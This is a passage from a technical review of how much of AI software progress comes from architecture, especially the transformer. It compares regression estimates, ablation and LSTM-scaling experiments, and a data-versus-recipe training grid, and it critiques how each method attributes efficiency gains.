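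A third figure, 61x, measures something else. Ho and colleagues take it from Hernandez and Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French translation. It covers only that task and those two systems, and it includes the effect of anything else that improved in the three years between them.

The 23% is architecture's share on the narrow line defined earlier, with a starting date of 2014. The remaining 77% includes every smaller change of architecture, along with better optimizers, better data and a better balance of parameters and data. Ho and colleagues separately estimated the gain from the better balance, which the Chinchilla work introduced, at 1.25x for models the size of GPT-2 and 1.6x for models the size of Google's PaLM. That is at most 5% of the total on a log scale. (The preprint had put the gain at 2x to 4x.) They give no figures for the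 other changes and say that experiments are better suited to measuring them, so the record sets no upper limit below 100% on architecture's share on the wide line.

The 23% is sensitive to how the cut in loss is converted into compute. A 5.4% cut is equivalent to 9.6x the compute only because, in the fitted formula, multiplying compute by about ten lowers the loss by 5.4%. If loss falls faster with compute than that, the same cut is equivalent to much less compute. The choice of formula also matters, since three of the alternatives gave the transformer a notably larger gain.

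The total is at least as uncertain as the transformer's gain. The share uses the total from the pooled halving time of 7.5 months. With the preferred formula's 6.1 months, the total over nine years would be about 210,000x and the transformer's share 18%. At the ends of the pooled interval, 1.7 and 22.5 months, the transformer's 9.6x gain would make up 5% and 68% of the total, respectively. This range is probably too wide, because a formula that gave such a different pace would also give a different gain for the transformer. Still, the interval around 9.6x understates the uncertainty of the share.

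Other changes came at about the same time as the transformer, and the transformer term may include some of their effect. Around 2018, developers moved from whole words to pieces of words as tokens. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which this change alone cut an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. For a model with a perplexity of 50, that is a 9% cut in loss, more than the whole estimated effect of the transformer. They found that vocabulary size hardly affected their estimate of the overall pace, with a halving time of 5.5 months instead of 6.1, but they don't report the same check for the transformer term.

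The length of the text a model can draw on may bias the estimate in the other direction. Transformers benefit more from long passages than recurrent networks do, so a test with short passages understates their advantage. Ho and colleagues didn't control for this. They also tried to measure progress among non-transformers alone, which would have shown how much progress happened without the new architecture. That estimate was too noisy to use, with a 90% interval for the halving time of –11.7 to 8.0 months.

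### Later estimates of the yearly rate

Newer work has mostly raised the estimate of total software progress. It also measures capability by benchmark scores instead of loss on Wikipedia text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability C, and assumed that

C = k·log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they used model families in which only the size varied, because a comparison within such a family can't confuse more compute with better algorithms. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

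The estimate depends heavily on k, which is uncertain. Using LLaMA 2 gives k = 0.20 and a fall of 4x a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a fall of 20x. Including statistical error widens the range to 1x to 50x a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result less, but found no good reason to drop it.

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models from 2023–2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average using his own subjective weights was 57x. The rates varied widely, from about 30,000-fold a year at an index score of 45 to only twofold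 at a score of 50. A commenter suspected that two large, inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44x for the weighted average and the same 16x for the median. According to MIRI's summary, his overall estimate for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Scher notes that he measured catch-up, the rate at which the training compute needed for a capability falls once a developer has reached it. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of a stronger model, which greatly reduces the work. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, so his rate is likely too high a denominator for a limit on architectures there. Later models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more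 compute for each answer.

In an essay for Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, Anson Ho, a joint first author on the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence and estimated progress at about 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He warned that he might give a different number on another day. One of his checks compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year.

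Not everyone has raised their estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates to get about 2.5x, but he is mainly interested in a different quantity, the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central figure, per year | Range |
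|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on three test texts, 2012–2023 | About 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Scher | Index of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted) | 2x–200x around his overall guess of 20x |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgement after a review | 10x | 2x–50x |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Published estimates | None given | 2x–6x |
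| Tadepalli | Four estimates, mainly of the cost of running models | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

None of these later estimates measures architecture's contribution separately. They affect its share only by changing the total rate of software progress. If recent architecture changes were found to be worth 2x a year, they would account for 63% of software progress if the total rate were 3x a year, 30% if it were 10x and 17% if it were 60x. It would be a mistake to calculate the transformer's share by comparing its 9.6x with one of the newer rates, because most of the models behind those rates came out long after the switch to the transformer.

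### How the method goes wrong

The main problem is that newer models are larger, use more compute and have better algorithms, so the same improvement can be attributed mostly to size or mostly to time. This shows in the fit, where neither yearly trend, for parameters or for data, is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one comes out higher in a resample, the other comes out lower, and only their combination is reasonably stable. Anson Ho says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. So the finding that nearly all progress came from better use of data deserves little weight.

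A second problem is the assumption that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what happens if they don't. He simplifies the formula to the data term alone and takes logarithms:

ln L = constant – β·ln D – b·t – β·ε

The yearly trend is b, and the rate of progress is b/β. The term ε is the amount by which a developer's software is better or worse than the average for its year. Nobody can observe ε, so the regression omits it, and the estimated effect of D includes any part of ε that is correlated with D.

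If developers with the best software also use the most data, β comes out too high and progress looks slower than it was. The error runs the other way if developers with weaker software make up for it with more data. The developers of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 reputedly made up for weaker algorithms with compute, but Whitfill finds it hard to say which pattern dominates. In his simulations with the study's own dates and dataset sizes, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between data and software quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was –0.5.

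Whitfill makes a first-pass estimate of the error by comparing two values of β. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is b/β, the fit would have overstated it about ninefold. This applies to the growth rate, so a fall of 3x a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13x a year. Anson Ho has called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

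Part of the gap may arise because the exponent is hard to estimate from these data. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and in most of that range curves with quite different exponents look alike. Whitfill says that the two values of β could differ for many reasons. The full correction would also shrink the 22,000x gain to about 3x in nine years. That is hard to reconcile with the comparison of gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, although the comparison covers a later period. A smaller correction seems more plausible, but the record doesn't show how much smaller it should be.

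The error affects the transformer's share much less than its gain. Suppose Whitfill's equation also had a term τ for the amount by which a transformer lowers ln L. The transformer's gain, in logs, is then τ/β, and the total gain over nine years is 9b/β. Dividing the first by the second gives τ/(9b), which doesn't contain β. The bias doesn't cancel completely, because it also distorts b and perhaps τ, but a share of around 20% could still be about right even if both gains were far too large. With the full ninefold correction, however, the transformer's gain would shrink from 9.6x to 1.3x, and a developer barred from using the transformer would have needed only 30% more compute. Estimating how much extra compute a limit would require depends on the gain, which is the less reliable of the two numbers.

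Gains from better data are also counted as "algorithms", because the formula includes the number of tokens but not their quality. Ho and colleagues mention a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when its training text included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources. The loss fell by 19%, more than three times the estimated effect of the transformer, with no change in the architecture. They expect this effect to apply to only a few of their models, but any general improvement in training text over the years would also enter the yearly trend and increase the total used to calculate the transformer's share.

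Finally, the main formula assumes that progress is worth the same factor at every scale. The transformer's estimated gain rises only from 8.4x to 9.6x between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, but the formula could hardly have produced a large change, because it multiplies the loss by the same s at every size. Ho, Denain and colleagues make a similar assumption and say they lack the data to test it. Experiments that train old and new designs side by side suggest that the transformer's advantage grows steeply with compute.

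## Estimating the share by controlled training experiments

A researcher who trains an LSTM and a transformer on the same text can measure the gap between them directly, because differences in date or data can't explain the result. But few people can afford to repeat a frontier training run with an outdated network, so the experiments use tiny models and the researchers have to extrapolate to larger ones.

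The most complete attempt at this estimate is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT. They wanted to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred from past models. They removed modern components from a transformer to measure how much each contributed. They also trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes to see whether the gap between them changes as compute grows.

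### Removing one component at a time

The ablations started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues swapped one component for an alternative, usually an older one, tried several learning rates, and compared the compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that value because it was the lowest that every version could reach. It is a poor result for a language model, equivalent to narrowing the next token to about 200 equally likely candidates (e^5.3 ≈ 200).

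| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU activation | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05x |

On the wide line, all of these count as architecture except the optimizer and the schedule.

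The optimizer figure depends heavily on how well the experimenters tune the older method, SGD, which AdamW improves on by adapting the step size for each parameter. SGD did very badly with batches of more than 128 passages, and came within 1.67x of AdamW only with small batches and other settings that another team had recently recommended. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method generally report larger gains for it than later papers that merely include it in a comparison.

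### Gains that combine to less than their product

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro Transformer", which combines the older normalization, activation function, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer should be 3.55x as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33x as efficient. When they included the switch from the LSTM, multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, but the modern transformer was only 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM.

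Their explanation is that the components have adapted to one another. They compare an ablation to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T. Removing one modern component from a modern network can reduce performance by more than adding that component to the old network would improve it.

In logs, 3.55x is 4.4 times as large as 1.33x, so an estimate that adds up separate results from published ablations would overstate the contribution of these four changes more than fourfold. But the size of this error is uncertain, because the 1.33x comes from lines fitted through models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the modern transformer's lead over the Retro one was 2.7x, much closer to the 3.55x product. (Its lead over the LSTM was then 5.9x.) The product is too high by either method, but only slightly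 by the second.

### A lead that grows with compute

Even 21.7x is a long way from 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues therefore asked whether the gains are larger in larger models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to about 20 million, on the same web text, with passages of 128 tokens and 40 training tokens per parameter. For each family they fitted

L = 1.9 + A/C^α

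where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The results were:

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

A tenfold increase in compute cuts the modern transformer's reducible loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. That sounds like a small difference, but it accumulates. If you set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that the LSTM needs, the transformer's gain comes out as

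G(C) = (A_LSTM/A_T)^(1/α_LSTM) · C^(α_T/α_LSTM – 1)

where C is the transformer's compute and the subscript T marks its constants. For the modern transformer the exponent on C is 0.093/0.067 – 1, or about 0.39, so the gain grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. This is a scale-dependent gain.

The measured thresholds follow the formula. The modern transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4 as to reach 5.3, and 27^0.39 is 3.6, so its lead should rise from 7.9x to about 28x. Gundlach and colleagues report 29x. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a lead of about 77x.

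The Retro Transformer's exponent is close to the modern one's, so most of the change in slope came with the transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues assume the later components give the same gain at every scale. That is reasonable within their experiments, but the small difference between the two exponents (0.089 and 0.093) would roughly double the 1.33x gain if it persisted up to 10^22 FLOP. They also compared AdamW with SGD at several sizes and found little difference in slope.

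### Rebalancing parameters and data

Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between network size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger network, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small models, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

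Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this error instead of measuring it. They took Chinchilla's fitted loss formula as the truth, entered the amounts that Kaplan's rule recommends, and worked out how much compute a well-balanced model would need for the same loss. In their units the rule is

N = 3.6 × 10^–6 · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

At 10^22 FLOP, it prescribes 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. Chinchilla's formula puts the best balance at about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. The predicted losses are 2.23 and 2.14, respectively, and closing that gap with compute alone takes 3.4 times as much compute.

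The two rules nearly coincide around 10^19 FLOP, where the gain is 1.0x. The gain rises to 1.2x at 10^20, about 7x at 10^23 and 18x at 10^24. The transformer's gain also grows with compute, but for a different reason. This one grows because developers who followed a slightly wrong rule moved further from the best balance as they used more compute.

OpenAI did not follow Kaplan's rule closely when it trained GPT-3. At GPT-3's compute budget, the rule calls for roughly 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, GPT-3's imbalance between parameters and data raised the compute needed by about 3x, while following the rule exactly would have raised it by 11x. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is therefore better read as the gain from correcting the rule than as the gain developers made.

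### The decomposition for 2023

For the compute of leading models in 2023, roughly 10^22 FLOP on their trend line, Gundlach and colleagues combine the pieces as follows.

| Change | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer, balanced by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| The rest | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360x | 100% |

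The last component matches the measured 1.33x for the smaller changes multiplied by 2x for mixture of experts. The 2x is an assumption based on published comparisons, because mixtures of experts are hard to train at this scale. Forethought thinks the true gain is larger and grows with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's own summary of the work, likewise objected that comparisons understate the gain if they don't find the best balance for each design separately.

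Architecture's share is 72% on the narrow line, about 81% on the middle line, and about 84% on the wide line. The remaining 16% on the wide line comes from rebalancing, which doesn't count as architecture because it changes no part of the network.

These figures come from the revised paper. The first version gave totals of 6,930x for 2023 and 21,400x for 2025, with 91% of the 2025 total coming from the transformer and the rebalancing together. Many summaries still repeat the old numbers. MIT FutureTech gives the 91%, and the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has 6,930x and "close to 90%". The revision halved the total for 2023 but hardly changed the combined share, which is now 88%.

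The 72% reflects the order in which the changes happened. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the LSTM along its own best balance of parameters and data, so the table's first row compares a well-balanced LSTM with a badly balanced transformer. The second row adds the gain from Chinchilla's correction of that balance. If both networks are well balanced from the start, the transformer's gain is 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300x, and its log share is 88%. For a developer who knows how to balance a model but isn't allowed to use the transformer, 1,300x is the better estimate of the loss.

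Both numbers are far above the 9.6x that Ho and colleagues found. Even if their total of 22,000x is right, a gain of 352x would be 59% of progress in logs, compared with 23% for a gain of 9.6x. Much of the disagreement comes from the form of their equation, which barely allows the transformer's advantage to grow with compute.

The revised total of 3,360x also falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or a long tail of small innovations could explain the gap. The gap may also be smaller, since Whitfill's criticism implies that 22,000x is too high.

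### The reference-point problem

Suppose nobody had invented a new algorithm after 2017, and developers had kept training the same early transformer, well balanced, with 4.2 times as much compute each year (the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues take from Epoch AI). The transformer's lead over the LSTM is 77x in 2017. Six years later, compute has risen about 5,500-fold. The lead grows with compute to the power of about 0.33, so the lead has grown 17-fold (5,500^0.33), to 1,300x. Somebody who measures efficiency against the LSTM would record a 60% improvement each year with no change in the algorithm.

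Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with modern transformers that use mixture of experts. The efficiency of ever-larger models of this design grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. The same models show a constant 2x gain, and therefore no growth, over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. Both measurements are correct and differ only in the baseline.

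So an annual rate of software progress doesn't show the rate of invention unless the baseline is recent or the gains are known not to depend on scale. The transformer's lead grew only because the architecture was combined with more compute. Forethought uses the numbers from the first version to calculate how much of the total depends on this combination. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it rises 155-fold, still mostly because of the transformer, and doubles about every 13 months.

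Statistical studies of old models can partly avoid this error. If a regression compares transformers trained with equal compute in different years, and the later ones are no better, it should show no progress. In practice, the effects of compute and date are hard to separate, and a formula that allows only constant gains will count some of the transformer's growing lead as progress over time.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

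A few months earlier, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago had proposed a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an advance compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps at high compute but brings little gain, or even does harm, at low compute. They were interested in export controls on chips. If the important advances were all compute-independent, a country without many chips could still make them.

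Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer in the compute-dependent group, with a gain of 20x to 50x. They base this range on the translation results in the original transformer paper. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, while the best earlier system for English to French used 7.7 × 10^19. The larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and roughly matched a combination of several models that had used 1.2 × 10^21. These are single comparisons at one scale, so they can't show that the gain grows with compute. To argue that it does, Sanderson and colleagues rely on theory and on earlier work with speech models.

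Their own experiments tested smaller changes on nanoGPT, a compact reimplementation of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss by the number the altered model needed to match that loss. When the altered model never matched it, they used that model's own best loss as the target.

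| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory. It cut training time by 22–34% but left the number of training steps almost unchanged. In multi-query attention, the parallel copies of the attention calculation share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. In sparse attention, each position draws on only some of the earlier positions.

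Sanderson and colleagues read the table as support for their two categories, since the last two changes harmed the small model but did almost no harm to the larger one. The upper rows support the categories less well, because the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.48x to 1.80x when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, these changes would soon be worth nothing. But two model sizes are too few to establish either a trend or that an advance is independent of compute.

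The larger model's published gains also don't match its losses. The baseline's lowest loss was 3.542, and sparse attention reached 3.418 in the same number of steps. By the stated method, that should give a gain above 1, but the published figure is 0.964x. Rotary encoding reached a much lower loss than layer normalization but has the smaller gain. Until somebody explains this, the right-hand column is weak evidence.

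The gains here nearly multiply, unlike in Gundlach's ablations. Multiplying the separate figures gives 3.65x for the small model and 1.92x for the larger one, close to the measured 3.48x and 1.80x. The reason may be that Sanderson and colleagues added components to an old model, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a modern one. Adding a component doesn't break anything that depended on the one it replaced. But the two groups tested different components, so this is a guess.

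*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), by a co-author of the Chicago paper, attributes "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances. That is much higher than their share would be in logs. Sanderson and colleagues' literature estimates for these advances are 20–50x for the transformer, 4.8–7x for sparse attention and 7–11x for mixture of experts. Rotary encoding and layer normalization, which are outside this group, bring 1.7x each. If all these gains multiply, the compute-dependent group accounts for 86–89% of the total in logs, almost the same as Gundlach's 88%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the groups contain different advances. The transformer's share is about 40% in this calculation and 72% in Gundlach's.

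### Testing the extrapolation

The largest of Gundlach's transformers took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, by the rule C ≈ 6ND, and the fits begin at 10^16 FLOP, according to the first version of the paper. A claim about models five orders of magnitude larger is therefore based on a line fitted over little more than one order of magnitude of compute.

The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues don't regard that as the real uncertainty. They also tested making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed at its measured value and changed only the slope beyond it, the total for 2023 ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The first range is more sensible, because the second also shifts the curves away from the measured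 losses.

The transformer's share of progress varies much less than its gain. If the other two factors stay at 3.7x and 2.6x, a total of 485x implies a transformer gain of 50x, or 63% of progress on a log scale, and a total of 35,860x implies a gain of 3,700x, or 78%. The transformer therefore accounts for most of the progress at both ends of this range, but the compute needed to replace it differs 70-fold.

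The LSTM might also have performed better with different settings. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate with equal care for both families, trying eight values at each of 11 sizes. But they took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 recipe for much smaller datasets. One of these was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the text. Removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own scaling curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which equals the transformer's whole measured lead at a loss of 5.3. Other settings might matter as much. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could shrink the gap or even change the slope, and say they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs.

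Depth is a particular worry, because their transformers gain layers as they grow but the LSTM always has one. They tried two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse at every size they tested and had a flatter curve. That justifies using one layer in networks of 20 million parameters. But the extrapolation to 2023 assumes a single-layer LSTM with billions of parameters, and it's hard to believe that anyone would build one.

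The training passages could bias the result in either direction. Training propagated errors back through only 32 tokens of the LSTM at a time, which limits what it can learn about longer connections. But limiting passages to 128 tokens also removes most of the transformer's advantage on long texts.

Scaling exponents also vary between set-ups by more than the gap of 0.026. Gundlach's transformer has an exponent of 0.093. A study with the same tokenizer and similar data found 0.092 to 0.106, and the Chinchilla work found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. Exponents should therefore be compared only within one set-up, and the gap might differ in another. It could also depend on scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits language-model losses with a steeper exponent at small scale than at large scale. The small-scale exponent varies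 somewhat between optimizers, while the large-scale one is nearly identical for all of them. If architectures behaved in the same way, part of the transformer's steeper slope would disappear in larger models.

The experiments also leave out improvements in data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most web datasets were within 3x of one another in efficiency, and whose creators claim a 10x gain for their own dataset. Adding a data gain of 3x to the total would lower the transformer's share from 72% to 64%, and a gain of 10x would lower it to 56%. The experiments measure only loss, so they miss differences in what the finished models can do.

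### Evidence from larger models

No one seems to have replicated the experiment with the original LSTM at a much larger scale. Gundlach's fits predict that a one-layer LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOP would do no better than an early transformer trained with about a seventieth of that compute. A university laboratory could afford such a run. If a well-tuned LSTM with several layers did much better than predicted, the 352x estimate would be too high.

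Evidence from other fields is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who found in 2021 that transformers also have a steeper curve than LSTMs on speech. But in 2022 Bansal and colleagues compared translation models, including hybrids of the two designs, and found little difference in how fast loss falls with more data.

The nearest large-scale test is *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which compared a redesigned LSTM, the xLSTM, with dense transformers modelled on Llama 2. Its 672 training runs covered models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM keeps a recurrent memory, but like a transformer it can process a passage in parallel during training and uses feed-forward layers, which alternate with its recurrent ones. It reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget. Beck and colleagues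 attribute this to the lower compute it needs for long passages, which leaves more of the budget for a larger network.

Several members of the team work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and both designs used a training recipe derived from xLSTM's own, which may have favoured it. The passages were also 8,192 tokens long, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute. Even if the transformer were level or slightly ahead, the result would be hard to reconcile with the idea that recurrent networks inherently fall behind by a factor of hundreds as compute grows.

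The xLSTM result doesn't contradict Gundlach's measurements, which concern the LSTM of 2017. The transformer replaced that network's recurrence with attention, but it also brought deep stacks of alternating layers and parallel training. The xLSTM has the deep stacks and parallel training without attention. Much of the 352x gain may therefore come from how the transformer arranges its layers and not from attention, and an experiment that swaps one complete network for another can't separate the two effects.

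## Separating better data from better model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs and transformers on the same text, so their results don't include any gain from better data. Beren Millidge thinks better data produced most of what is called algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, he argues that forecasters should count compute, algorithms and data separately, instead of labeling everything except compute "algorithmic".

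### Millidge's case for data

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, whose dense models have almost the same architecture as Llama 2 but score far higher on benchmarks. He thinks a developer with unlimited text of the kind Llama 2 was trained on would need orders of magnitude more compute to match these models. He credits Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and includes a lot of synthetic text (text generated by other models), such as maths, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He expects Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody tests models on such text.

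Millidge also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year. As far as he can tell, most of it comes from large AI developers.

He offers very little measurement, and says himself that the case is "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 comparison also mixes several factors. Training a model of the same size on more tokens takes more compute (C ≈ 6ND), so part of Qwen3's lead is ordinary scaling. Developers' spending on data shows that they expect it to help, but not how much compute it saves them.

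In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks that data probably accounts for most of the gains. He finds distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, the most persuasive part of the argument. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. But Ho isn't convinced that the numbers support the argument, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

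Millidge proposed separating the effects of better data and better model recipes by training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with compute held fixed. He would bet heavily that the data matters more.

### A grid of recipes and corpora

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public body of text, or corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model with published code and data. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The newest has about a trillion tokens of English. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describes how they were selected from a larger web collection with a trained classifier.

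Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with roughly 300 million parameters. All runs used the same tokenizer and passage length. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. These come from a standard set that *OLMES* (2024) describes as multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and factual knowledge.

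The compute gain is the budget a reference recipe or corpus needed to reach a given score, divided by the smallest budget at which a newer one reached the same score. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a gain of 12.0x, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x.

Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24x more efficiency gains from data than from recipes. The 3.24 is 12.0 divided by 3.7, a ratio of two multipliers, and says nothing directly about shares. They don't calculate log shares, but the arithmetic is short:

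log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) ≈ 66%

That leaves 34% for recipes, so data's contribution is about 1.9 times as large, not 3.24 times.

### The combined gain is smaller than the product

Those shares are based on the assumption that the two gains multiply, giving a total of about 44x. But when Patel and Han measured the gain from changing both at once, they got 1.57x a year, which compounds to only 15x over six years.

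The gap could be an artefact if the figures came from different compute budgets. Patel and Han give yearly rates of 1.51x for data and 1.24x for recipes, which compound to 12x and 3.7x, so these two rates belong to the 10^19 FLOP budget. They don't state the budget for the joint rate, but it can hardly be small, because their runs start at 10^17 FLOP and the joint 15-fold saving needs a reference run of at least 1.5 × 10^18. Only their two largest budgets, 3.16 × 10^18 and 10^19, are large enough. If the joint rate belongs to the smaller of these, closing the gap would require the combined gain to triple as compute rose about threefold, which is implausible.

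Random error of the reported size doesn't explain the gap either. The one-standard-deviation range for the joint rate gives 11x to 20x over six years, while multiplying the low ends of the two separate ranges gives 26x. It seems more likely that the gains overlap, so a better recipe adds less once the data is good.

The gain attributed to new recipes depends on the order of the changes. Starting from the 2019 recipe and corpus, new recipes give a 3.7x gain if they come before the new data, but only 15/12, or 1.25x, if they come after it. A Shapley split averages the two cases.

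| Calculation from Patel and Han's figures | Data | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Log shares, as if the gains multiplied to 44x | 66% | 34% |
| Shares of 15x, recipes first | 52% | 48% |
| Shares of 15x, data first | 92% | 8% |
| Shares of 15x, Shapley average | 72% | 28% |

At this scale, a developer that could improve its data but had to keep GPT-2's recipe would have needed only about 1.25 times as much compute to match a developer with both improvements. Using the 3.7x figure for this restriction would overstate the compute needed threefold.

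Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They fitted a model to the benchmark scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed amount, and it explained 88% of the variation. But this kind of test can hardly detect overlap between the gains. In a hypothetical case, the seven recipes and seven corpora improve in even steps, scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and the overlap grows as both improve. The additive model would then explain about 97% of the variation even if the combined gain were 15x instead of 44x. The 88% is therefore compatible with a large overlap, and some of the remaining 12% must be noise because each combination of recipe and corpus was run only once.

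### Architecture's part of the recipe gain

GPT-2 and OLMo 2 are both dense transformers with attention in every layer, so architecture's share of the gain is zero on the narrow and middle lines.

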